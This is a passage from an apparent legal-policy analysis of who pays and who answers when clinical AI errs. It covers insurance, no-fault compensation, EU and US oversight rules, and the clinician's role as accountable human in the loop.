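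| French rule on hospital equipment | The hospital pays if the court regards the miss as a failure of equipment. | The equipment worked, so the patient must rely on other rules. |
| Parliament's 2020 draft, if the tool were high-risk | The hospital pays up to €2 million, even without a defect. | The hospital probably pays nothing under the draft, since the AI's output did not cause the harm. |
| Common enterprise | The developer and the hospital pay jointly, with the radiologist if she is a member. | The same group may pay, although the tool worked. |

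Under every rule, the tool and the radiologist both erred in the missed bleed, and only the radiologist erred in the overruled alert.

The rules differ in how they attribute the harm. Product liability attributes it to a property of the software, and so to the company that put the software on the market, without requiring a finding that an engineer did something wrong. Operator liability attributes it to the organisation that ran the system. Common enterprise liability attributes it to the group and, by design, does not determine each member's part.

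The duty to answer is mainly a duty to pay. Under the EU directive, a developer may also have to disclose how it tested the tool, and a court may require it to present the results in terms the patient can understand. This comes closest to giving an account, but it happens only if the patient sues and the case does not settle first. The directive does not require the radiologist to explain anything, even in the case of the overruled alert, where her decision alone caused the harm. To seek an explanation from her, the patient would have to bring a negligence claim or complain to her professional regulator.

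## Compulsory insurance and compensation funds in statutes and proposals

A patient who wins a strict liability claim against the developer of the CT tool still has to collect the money, and the developer may be a small firm with few assets apart from its code. Compulsory insurance addresses this problem without changing the liability rules. A court or a settlement still determines whether the developer, the hospital or the radiologist owes damages, and the liable party's insurer then pays them up to the policy limit. If nobody is liable, the insurer pays nothing, whereas a no-fault scheme pays injured patients without finding anyone at fault.

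Some advocates of compulsory insurance also hope that insurers will act as private supervisors of clinical AI. An insurer that expects to pay for missed bleeds has a reason to find out how well the tool detects them, and it can charge more or refuse cover if the tool performs poorly.

### How insurers can govern conduct

Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI systems, the problem arises when insurers cannot fully observe how likely accidents are or how hard their customers try to prevent them. The paper cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. A duty to insure could therefore weaken the incentive to take care that strict liability is supposed to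 create, unless the insurer restores it.

*Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, describes seven activities through which insurers can act like regulators. They include pricing by risk, choosing which customers to accept, handling claims, helping customers prevent losses and dealing with public authorities. Five practical channels matter most for the CT tool.

Before selling a policy, an insurer asks about the risk. It could ask the developer for test results on each type of scanner, and ask the hospital how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. The answers are useful only if the insurer's staff can judge them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that annual questionnaires answered in good faith are inadequate for AI, because its capabilities and weaknesses change from month to month.

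If premiums followed claims, a hospital with more missed bleeds would pay more the next year. But a single hospital may face only a few serious claims in a decade, each arriving years after the scan, so its premium would partly reflect luck and a version of the software it no longer uses. How far premiums change behaviour also depends on their size, which economists have modelled.

**Required audits.** *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends recurring technical tests and audits of the organisation, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports that at least one AI liability policy on the market is tied to an audit. An insurer could require a second radiologist to reread a monthly sample of the scans that the tool cleared. Of the five channels, audits come closest to checking whether the tool and its users respond to bleeding. The insurer needs access to the hospital's data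 and must be willing to cancel the policy. Insurers have a reason to hesitate under American law, because an insurer that takes on serious safety work can be liable for doing it carelessly.

**Exclusions.** A policy might exclude scanners on which the developer never tested the tool, which would encourage the hospital to keep the tool within its proven limits. But if the hospital ignores the exclusion, the policy may not cover the patient's claim. A legislator who makes insurance compulsory therefore has to restrict the exclusions that insurers can use against victims, which weakens insurance as a way to encourage safe use. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, warned that insurers seemed ready to exclude some or all uses of AI because they could not price them. If insurance were compulsory,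 such a refusal would take the tool out of use, and insurers would in effect decide which clinical AI hospitals may have.

After paying the patient, an insurer may seek recourse, which means recovering the money from another party that was at fault. For example, the hospital's insurer could pursue the developer over a faulty update, but it would need records showing which version ran, what it displayed and what the radiologist did next. Recourse against the radiologist would be harder to justify if she had only seconds to read each scan, and could turn her into a liability sink.

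All five channels depend on loss data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes pooling reports of incidents and near misses with insurers' claims records, in a standard format. Its precedent is the Closed Claims Project, in which researchers used insurers' files on anaesthesia malpractice to develop new safety measures, which reduced premiums and enlarged the insurance market. The precedent is encouraging, but an update to a CT tool can make last year's claims a poor guide to this year's risk, whereas patients' airways change little from one decade to the next.

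Opinions differ on whether insurers have enough incentive to promote safety. The Cato Institute's *How insurance substitutes regulation* gives two reasons to think they do. An insurer that finds cheap precautions can win customers by lowering premiums, and once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains most from any fall in risk. Stern, Goldfarb and colleagues (2022), in *AI Insurance*, apply this reasoning to health care and expect insurers to be keenest to cover AI products that are demonstrably safe and effective. *The Dark Side of Insurance* accepts that an individual insurer gains from lower risk in the short term, but argues that insurers as a group depend on continuing risk to stay in business. A more modest objection is that an insurer's precautions may only offset the carelessness its policy encouraged, leaving patients about as safe as they would be without insurance.

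An insurer also wants fewer and cheaper claims, which is a different aim from keeping humans in control. If claims records showed that radiologists were usually wrong when they overruled the CT tool, an insurer might charge hospitals more if they let radiologists do so. Patients might be safer, but radiologists would have less freedom to disagree with the tool.

### The robotics resolution of 2017

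In its resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament (2017) called obligatory insurance a possible answer to the difficulty of allocating responsibility for increasingly autonomous robots. Paragraph 59 asked the Commission to examine several options:

- a compulsory scheme in which the producers or owners of certain categories of robot would take out cover;
- a compensation fund that would do more than pay for uninsured damage;
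- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contribute to the fund or jointly buy insurance;
- a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee at launch and regular contributions;
- an EU register in which each robot's number would lead to details of its fund, the contributors and any limits on liability for damage to property.

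The last option in the paragraph was the status of electronic person, which raises separate problems. An annex proposed giving investigators access to source code and input data when they need them to examine an accident.

Some of these options would affect control more than others. Regular contributions could rise when a tool performs badly, but a single fee at launch could not. Limited liability would give companies a reason to join the fund, but a developer that had paid its contribution would have less to lose from further injuries. Limited liability is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 52, in which Parliament said that the law should not restrict a victim's damages for injury merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. The scheme might not have covered the CT tool, since Parliament listed physical form among the defining features of a smart robot, and the tool may be only a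 program on a server.

The insurance industry objected at once. In Commercial Risk's *Compulsory cover for robots proposal rejected*, Nicolas Jeanmart of Insurance Europe, the industry's federation, said that compulsory cover works only in specific cases, where conditions such as enough claims data and a high level of standardisation are met. The point about data is hard to dismiss, even though insurers prefer to choose their customers, and Parliament took it up three years later.

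### The insurance duty in the 2020 draft

The draft regulation that the European Parliament attached to its 2020 resolution was more precise about who had to insure. Article 4(4) required the frontend operator of a high-risk system, such as a hospital, to hold enough liability insurance to cover the compensation set out in the draft. The backend operator had to have business or product liability cover for its services. An existing compulsory policy was enough if it covered the same amounts, so a hospital with sufficient malpractice insurance might not have needed a new policy.

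Parliament admitted that insurers lacked historical claims data. It expected that a market left to itself would produce uniform policies at excessive prices, and that operators would choose the cheapest policy over the best cover. This is a serious problem for relying on insurers to supervise clinical AI, since a hospital that buys a policy only to comply with the law has little reason to prefer an insurer that inspects its radiology department. Parliament wanted the Commission to work with insurers on better data and new types of policy. In the preamble, it also suggested insuring the product instead of the responsible person, which could spare the patient a dispute between several insurers.

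Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU compensation fund but encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional events in which the damage far exceeded the draft's limits. It also allowed for funds to cover harm from systems not yet classified as high-risk and insured.

The insurance duty never became law, and it might not have covered clinical AI if it had. The draft associated high risk with harm that strikes unknown people at random, such as passers-by in a public square. Its preamble contrasted this with surgery in a hospital, where the people affected are known and have usually consented. The Commission could still have listed some clinical systems as high-risk, but the example suggests that Parliament was thinking mainly of machines in public places.

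Academics still propose the idea. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* recommends that the hospital or company deploying an autonomous clinical AI system be strictly liable and carry insurance or obtain an indemnity from the manufacturer. Developers would also have to monitor the system after sale and intervene if it began to behave dangerously. This duty would do more than insurance to keep the system under control, because it requires someone to watch it.

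### Duties already in force

Article 10(16) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, already requires manufacturers of medical devices, including diagnostic software, to have measures in place to provide "sufficient financial coverage" for their potential product liability. The coverage must be proportionate to the device's risk class and type and to the size of the company.

This is less than compulsory insurance, because the text does not require a policy and a company could perhaps rely on its own reserves. The law firm bnt points out in *Does the new Medical Devices Regulation offer any added value?* that the regulation does not explain how to measure sufficiency. Taking account of the company's size helps small developers, but a patient with brain damage needs the same care whatever the developer's size. The regulation also refers to the 1985 product liability directive.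 For products covered by the 2024 directive, this now means the new rules, which do not allow ceilings on damages, so a developer may need more cover than before.

Article 10(14) could help with recourse. If a regulator believes that a device has caused damage, it must, on request, help the injured patient or the patient's health insurer obtain the manufacturer's documentation. Data protection and intellectual property rules limit this duty, and the regulator may decline where courts normally handle such disclosure.

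Clinicians also have insurance duties. The EU's 2011 directive on cross-border healthcare requires member states to ensure that professional liability insurance, or an equivalent guarantee, covers treatment on their territory. Doctors in the United Kingdom need adequate insurance or indemnity to practise. Since 2021, Germany has required doctors who treat publicly insured patients to hold cover of at least €3 million per case. France's insurance duty also applies to hospitals and producers of health products. In the United States, the American Medical Association wants AI companies to carry insurance as well.

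In the CT case, these duties mean that there is probably money to pay compensation if the radiologist or the hospital was negligent. Compensation from the developer is less certain because the regulation is vague about the cover a developer must have.

### Why the car is an imperfect model

Both resolutions took compulsory motor insurance as their model. Under EU law, a vehicle must be insured before anyone drives it. An injured person can claim directly against the insurer, and a guarantee body pays when the driver is uninsured or untraceable, so compensation does not depend on the driver's wealth.

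Parliament noted in 2017 that motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas a scheme for robots would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. A car usually has one policy, but the missed bleed could involve the radiologist's, the hospital's and the developer's, and the three insurers might spend years arguing over their shares.

Medicine adds further difficulties. A pedestrian is usually healthy before a car hits her, so the injury is easy to identify, but the CT patient was already bleeding at the time of the scan, and an expert must estimate how much of the brain damage prompt treatment would have prevented. Motor insurers can also calculate premiums from vast numbers of similar claims.

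Most car crashes are independent, but copies of a program fail together. If an update makes the CT tool miss thin bleeds, patients in a hundred hospitals may suffer the same injury in a week. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists aggregation clauses, which determine how a policy treats many losses with one cause, among the terms that AI insurers need to settle. A clause that caps the total payout protects the insurer from ruin but could leave the last patients to claim with little or nothing.

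Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This arrangement would transfer well to clinical AI, because a hospital's insurer could pay the patient before the companies settle their dispute.

### No-fault schemes in New Zealand and Sweden

*Artificial intelligence in Healthcare and its Challenges to Liability Law* (Cascao, 2023) lists New Zealand, the five Nordic countries, France and Belgium as having some form of no-fault insurance for patients. It distinguishes this insurance from strict liability, which still requires the patient to pursue a particular defendant. The Niskanen Center notes that the US states of Virginia and Florida have limited schemes.

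New Zealand's scheme began in 1974 and covers all personal injury. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes how it handles medicine. Patients cannot sue for damages but can claim for a treatment injury, meaning one that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given all the circumstances, including their underlying health. The Accident Compensation Corporation, the public body that runs the scheme, gathers the evidence and issues a written decision, which the patient can appeal. A levy on people in work funds compensation for injured earners, and general taxation funds it for everyone else. Between 1992 and 2005, patients had to show a medical error. Removing that condition allowed more patients to receive compensation and increased the cost.

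The governing statute, the Accident Compensation Act 2001, does not mention AI, but its definition of treatment includes diagnosis, failure to treat in time and the failure of a device or tool. The scheme should therefore cover a wrong output from diagnostic software. The Act excludes injuries that result solely from a decision about allocating resources, which could matter if a bleed was missed only because the hospital employed too few radiologists.

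Sweden reaches a similar result through insurance. Its Patient Injury Act of 1996 requires care providers to hold patient insurance, and the regions, which run most health care, do so through a mutual insurer called Löf. Regional taxes therefore cover most of the cost. The patient need not show negligence, but the injury must usually have been avoidable, judged by what an experienced specialist would have done. The Act also covers incorrect diagnoses and faults in medical equipment, which could again include those involving AI. Löf rejects more than half of the claims it receives.

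### The argument for extending no-fault compensation to AI

Holm and colleagues limit their argument to advisory AI. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who believes, correctly, that a program diagnoses chest pain better than the average cardiologist. The program gives a 76% probability for a condition that fits the symptoms, and she treats the patient for it. But the patient has a rare condition that makes this treatment dangerous.

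A court would struggle to find anyone at fault. The doctor was under time pressure and followed advice that was usually better than her own judgement, as her department had told her to. The developer may be unable to explain the error and could argue that nobody could have foreseen it. A rival program's success with the same patient would not show that this one was defective, because two programs may each identify 97% of patients with a cancer and miss different people. As hospitals adopt more accurate tools, patients may suffer fewer errors but have less chance of compensation when one occurs.

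Compensation under a no-fault scheme would depend only on whether the outcome was unexpected and harmful. The patient would not have to find out why the program failed or why the doctor believed it. Holm and colleagues suggest that the state, developers and manufacturers could pay into a fund.

The argument is persuasive about the burden of litigation, but the two questions are harder than they look. Holm and colleagues concede that deciding what counts as unexpected brings back something close to causation. In the CT case, for example, bleeding can cause brain damage even after excellent care. A fund limited to AI errors would also have to decide what an AI error is. It would compensate the patient whose bleed the AI missed but not the patient whose radiologist overruled a correct alert, although both have the same injury. Holm and colleagues hope such a fund would eventually lead to a scheme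 for all medical injuries, which would remove the distinction.

### Deterrence and recourse

The usual objection to no-fault schemes is that people will not take care if they don't have to pay damages. Cohen and Dehejia's study lends this some support, since it also linked no-fault motor laws in American states to more traffic deaths. But the comparison with hospitals is loose. An employed radiologist with insurance seldom pays damages herself under negligence law either, so a no-fault scheme changes her finances very little. AHRQ's *No-fault compensation for medical injuries* (2011) summarizes an article in which David Studdert and Troyen Brennan discuss the presumption that removing liability weakens the incentive to provide good care, and outline how the United States could adopt a scheme like Sweden's.

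The developer's incentives are a greater concern, since liability may be the main cost it faces when its tool fails. Holm and colleagues answer that the fund could take over the patient's legal rights and sue the manufacturer over faults in design or production. Without such recourse, taxpayers would subsidise poor software. A public fund would have the money and expertise to sue, and it might find a pattern across claims from many hospitals that no single patient could see. Holm and colleagues also allow for a hybrid in which a patient brings a negligence claim if a clinician clearly breached a duty.

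Discipline can proceed separately from compensation. In New Zealand, patients can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, an independent official. The Accident Compensation Corporation must also notify the responsible authority if its claims reveal a risk to the public. Supporters of no-fault schemes also say that clinicians report errors more readily when doing so does not expose them to a lawsuit. If so, a national scheme would collect the near-miss and injury data that insurers of clinical AI lack.

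Compensation and discipline do not let a wronged patient hold the wrongdoer to account, as a lawsuit does. In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie examines medical AI through the theory that tort law exists for this purpose, and criticises reforms that treat tort law mainly as a tool for deterrence and compensation. On this theory, a payment from a fund does not replace holding the hospital to account.

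### The CT case under cover and under no-fault

Suppose the law requires the developer, the hospital and the radiologist to hold insurance. After the missed bleed, the patient must still prove a defect or negligence. If she succeeds, an insurer pays. If both the tool and the radiologist met a reasonable standard, she receives nothing from any of the insurers. After the overruled alert, the insurer of the hospital or the radiologist pays if overruling the tool was negligent, and the developer's policy is irrelevant.

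In New Zealand, the patient would probably not need to mention the scan. She was hurt in a fall, and the scheme covers accidents, so it would pay for her care in both versions. A patient whose bleed began without an accident would have to show a treatment injury. In Sweden, the claim would depend on whether an experienced specialist would have seen the bleed and whether earlier treatment would have limited the damage. This is fairly easy to show for the overruled alert, because the tool had already marked the place. For the missed bleed, it depends on how visible the blood was.

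Neither compulsory insurance nor a no-fault compensation scheme changes who acted. Under compulsory insurance, liability law still decides whom to attribute the act to. A no-fault scheme can pay without attributing it to anyone, so in New Zealand the claim for the fall might be settled before anyone noticed that the radiologist had overruled the tool.

The duty to pay passes to an insurer or a fund that had no part in reading the scan. An insurer that audits the hospital may obtain a detailed account of the queue, the alarm threshold and the overruled alerts, but it has no general duty to share that account with the patient. She would have to seek an explanation through the hospital's own disclosure, a complaint to a regulator or, where the law still allows one, a lawsuit.

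## The clinician as accountable human in the loop in statutes and professional rules

An insurer can pay for a missed bleed without anyone at the company having looked at the scan. The accountable human in the loop is a regime built around the person who did look. Under it, the radiologist must approve the CT tool's result or be able to stop it, and she answers for the outcome. This is close to how medicine already works, and legislators have enacted parts of it. But the phrase "human in the loop" can refer to three different duties:

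- a human must be present when the decision is made;
- a human must be able to understand the AI's output and override it;
- a human must answer for the result.

A hospital that has a radiologist sign every report meets the duty to have a clinician present, even if she has only a few seconds for each scan. If it also gives her the AI tool's error rates and enough time to disagree, she can override the tool, but it may still be unclear who answers for a mistake. The law can also hold her answerable when she had neither that information nor enough time. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) notes that people broadly accept oversight as a physician's responsibility but disagree about what it involves.

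### The EU AI Act and its dates for medical devices

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For the CT tool, the developer might show the radiologist which region the tool flagged and how often it misses thin bleeds.

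Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation or professional using the system, which here is the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That is short for medical claims, which patients often bring years after the injury.

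Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions the time needed for oversight. A radiologist with too many scans to review properly arguably lacks the necessary support required by Article 26, but that article also preserves the hospital's freedom to organise its own resources. Article 14 also does not require a human to approve each output. A system that reads CT scans autonomously could comply if a competent person monitored it and could switch it off. This arrangement fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control better than the stricter account of Braun and colleagues.

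The articles do not make the overseer liable either. Regulators can fine a developer or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although member states decide how far fines apply to public bodies. National law still determines whether the radiologist owes the patient damages.

These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. In May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed that the duties would apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage. The later date applies to the CT tool if, like most diagnostic software, it needs an independent body's approval before sale. As of 5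 December 2026, a hospital using the tool does not yet have to comply with Article 26.

It may never have to, because in December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Legislators would then have to write any equivalent duties into medical device law.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

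Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover explicit consent, decisions that a law authorises and some contracts. Decisions based on health data are exempt only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

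A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 7 December 2023 made it harder for a hospital to argue that a radiologist's signature takes the CT tool outside Article 22. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If Article 22 had covered only the bank's final step, companies could have avoided it by splitting the process in two.

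The same reasoning could apply to a radiologist who signs whatever the tool produces. The tool's "clear" result might then count as the decision, even though her name is on the report. But the ruling concerned credit, and a court would have to decide whether classifying a scan counts as a decision about the patient. It would also need evidence of how much the radiologists relied on the tool. A low override rate would be ambiguous, because radiologists seldom need to overrule an accurate tool. Reading times and how often radiologists caught planted errors would be better evidence.

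The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, even if a person is present. But neither the GDPR nor the British Act makes the person involved answer for a wrong diagnosis.

French law comes closer to requiring an explanation. Since 2021, a health professional who uses a medical device based on machine learning has had to inform the patient and, where appropriate, explain the resulting interpretation. The device's designers must ensure that its workings can be explained to users. In the CT case, the radiologist or another doctor would have to tell the patient about the tool before anyone knew that something had gone wrong.

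### State laws in the United States

A task force of the Minnesota Medical Association (2026) found that most American AI rules cover all sectors and affect health care without mentioning it. State laws that reserve medical decisions for clinicians tend to cover only one kind of decision each.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so. The law would protect the CT patient if her insurer refused to pay for a second scan, but it does not govern how the hospital read the first one.

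Texas Senate Bill 1188, whose AI provisions took effect on 1 September 2025, allows a practitioner to use AI to help with a diagnosis if she acts within the scope of her licence and reviews the records that the AI creates. She must also tell patients that she uses it. The statute does not set a minimum time for the review or require the hospital to allow time for it.

Illinois went further in August 2025, but only for psychotherapy. AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently or communicate with clients as a therapist, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan AI drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

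A federal rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms, an early version of which the American Medical Association (AMA) opposed, also imposes a duty to look for faults. The final version requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm. It is unclear how a radiologist could do this for the CT tool by herself, since she sees one patient at a time and would need error rates broken down by group.

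State laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so these laws bind clinicians and insurers unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

### Medical boards and the RISE Act

State medical boards license and discipline physicians. Their umbrella body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, issued guidance on AI in 2024 that the boards can choose whether to follow. Under the guidance, physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI, should apply their own judgement to its output, and should be able to give a reason for following or rejecting a recommendation. The radiologist who overruled the alert would have to explain why she took the bright patch for a flaw in the image.

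Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA, which favours shared liability, told Law360 that the principles create a new duty and make the physician solely liable for harm. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was also surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. Their objections are fair as a criticism of the message to physicians. But the guidance does not by itself release a hospital or developer from a lawsuit, because boards decide on licences, while courts decide on damages.

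The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a physician or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing how the model works and tell professionals about its known limits and failures. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, as will the AI LEAD Act, which would instead hold developers liable.

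The bill relies on the same idea as the learned intermediary doctrine, that an informed professional stands between the product and the patient. Publishing the CT tool's miss rate would help the radiologist control the tool, but it would not shorten her queue. The developer would also have less financial reason to improve the tool once its documents were in order.

The rules differ in which of the three duties they impose:

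| Rule | Human present | Able to understand and override | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | During use, but not for each case | Required of the developer and the hospital | The developer and the hospital, to regulators |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Implied, since a token signature may not be enough | The organisation that controls the data |
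| California SB 1120 | Yes, for insurers' decisions on medical necessity | The professional must be competent in the issue | The insurer, to state regulators |
| Texas SB 1188 | Yes, to review AI-created records | Not specified | The practitioner |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | Yes | Assumed of the physician | The physician |
| RISE Act (bill) | Yes, a licensed professional | Supported by published documents | Mainly the professional, since the developer is protected |

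### The case for an answerable clinician

The patient in the CT case knows who signed the report, so she can ask for an explanation without first finding out which company trained the model or who set its alarm threshold. The radiologist can describe what she saw and why she reached her conclusion, and a professional body can restrict the radiologist's practice if she was incompetent. Insurers and compensation funds do not provide a comparable explanation or form of discipline.

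Courts also have a standard for judging the clinician. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces how English law developed it. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without muscle relaxants or restraint. His doctors were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice at the time. *Bolitho* (1997) added that such an opinion must have a logical basis. A judge can therefore reject a common practice that makes no sense, including a failure to use available diagnostic technology.

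Some American scholars expect malpractice law to require doctors to use machines once the machines are demonstrably better at a diagnosis. Berz argues that better statistics are not enough, because a tool that performs best on average may still fail for a minority group, and a doctor can only act reasonably on information she can understand. On this view, a duty to use or follow AI arises only if an institution has validated the tool and the doctor has enough information about it, both before adoption and with each output. A court would therefore examine why the radiologist dismissed the correct alert, and would not find her negligent merely because the tool had a better record than she did.

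The argument from trust is that patients confide in a doctor, who owes them loyalty and can take their wishes into account. A radiologist or emergency physician can learn that the patient takes blood thinners or has had headaches for a week, and may then order another scan even if the first looks clear. A signature preserves that trust only if patients are right to think that somebody considered their case.

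### Liability sinks and the moral crumple zone

The main objection to the regime is that it can turn clinicians into liability sinks, who answer for a system they don't control. Lawton and colleagues argued in 2024 that under the usual model of AI support, the clinician only sense-checks the machine's recommendation but remains legally accountable for the decision.

Lawton and colleagues also worried about effects on clinicians and patients beyond legal liability. A clinician involved in a serious error may suffer lasting distress, and being blamed for a machine's mistake could make it worse. Checking recommendations also leaves her less time to discuss what the patient wants. They therefore proposed exploring other ways of using AI. For example, the CT tool could measure changes between two scans and leave the diagnosis to the radiologist, instead of proposing one for her to confirm.

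Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) had described a similar pattern in other industries. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, had moments to understand what was happening. Public accounts stressed the pilots' errors more than the design that had left them unprepared.

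The missed bleed fits this pattern. The hospital bought the tool partly so that radiologists could work faster, then relied on them to read carefully enough to catch its errors. Each scan may be easy to read, but nobody can read hundreds with full attention when almost all are normal. Experiments can test how often clinicians catch an AI's errors and whether jurors blame them for the ones they miss.

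The term "liability sink" poorly describes the radiologist who overruled the alert. She had the correct information and the authority to act on it. If she also had enough time, calling her one would excuse her own mistake. The tool's history still matters, because a radiologist who has seen fifty false alarms that week has learned to distrust it.

### Shared liability, validation and time to disagree

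One reply is to keep the clinician answerable for her own part and make others liable for theirs. The radiologist would answer for reading the image carelessly, the hospital for understaffing and the developer for a defective threshold. This matches liability to what each can control, but the patient would again have difficulty separating their contributions. Participants at a summit held by the medical journal JAMA warned that the parties may blame one another and that their contracts may shift liability, according to Medical Brief.

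Berz would shift part of the burden of justification to the people who design, approve and endorse a tool, while leaving the clinician responsible at the point of care. If the hospital had tested the CT tool on its own scanners and told its radiologists where it was reliable, the radiologists would have a reasonable basis for trusting it there. If it had not, the court could ask why the hospital expected them to use the tool at all. Berz would also allow a court to draw an inference against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information under its control, so a hospital that deleted the logs could not benefit from the resulting uncertainty. This would help the patient more than the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

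The validation argument has a drawback, because a hospital's endorsement of a tool is meant to inform clinicians' decisions about overriding it but can also make them less free to do so. English courts treat clinical guidelines as strong evidence of good practice and expect a doctor who departs from them to explain why. Once a hospital has endorsed the CT tool, a radiologist who disagrees with it may feel that she needs a stronger justification than one who follows it.

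That freedom also depends on working conditions. Medical Economics reports on a study whose co-author Christopher Myers compares doctors expected to master AI on their own to pilots who must design their aircraft during the flight. The study recommends training, feedback and a workplace that helps physicians decide when to trust the tool. For the CT department, this would mean a limit on scans per hour, feedback on missed bleeds and a second reader for disagreements. A manager would also have to accept that some correct overrides will slow the department down. None of the American rules above requires these measures, and the EU's "necessary support" at best requires them indirectly.

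### The American Medical Association's framework and November policy

The AMA, the largest physicians' group in the United States, published its own division of responsibility on 29 October 2026. Its release, AMA *advances framework for clinical AI liability*, presented clear accountability as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation. As Vaidya (2026) explains in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the framework gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The framework covers responsibility for decisions and actions as well as failures, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

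The AMA's other policies would keep clinical authority with physicians. In June 2026 the AMA adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool under physician oversight, not an autonomous decision-maker. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* lists further terms, including that AI tools must work with a physician-led team and that the treating physician must direct their use.

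The AMA wants developers to support that authority by supplying safety and efficacy data and explanations that physicians can interpret and act on. Under an earlier AMA policy, reported by Nashville Medical News, developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses because they are best placed to manage that liability.

Health systems would be responsible for how they introduce AI. The AMA advises them to first settle who is accountable, then set up processes for evaluating vendors and monitoring tools. The earlier policy also assigns all applicable liability to whoever requires the use of a tool. If the hospital required radiologists to use the CT tool, it would bear the liability for the tool's errors.

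The October framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover another's losses, so a hospital that has indemnified a developer pays even if the patient wins a claim against the developer. This can make sense if the hospital's misuse of the tool caused the loss, but when the clause covers defects in the tool itself, the cost falls on a party that cannot repair them. A small practice may have too little bargaining power to refuse such a clause.

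In the second week of November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). It also wants laws that oblige AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance data. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harm from products whose use they require. The AMA gave the example of an AI recommendation that seems plausible but is based on incomplete laboratory results, when the physician may be unable to check what data the system received.

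At the same time, the AMA defended physicians' exclusive position. Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes supporting health care from practising medicine, and its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* excludes AI from licensing. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March had already proposed model laws to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

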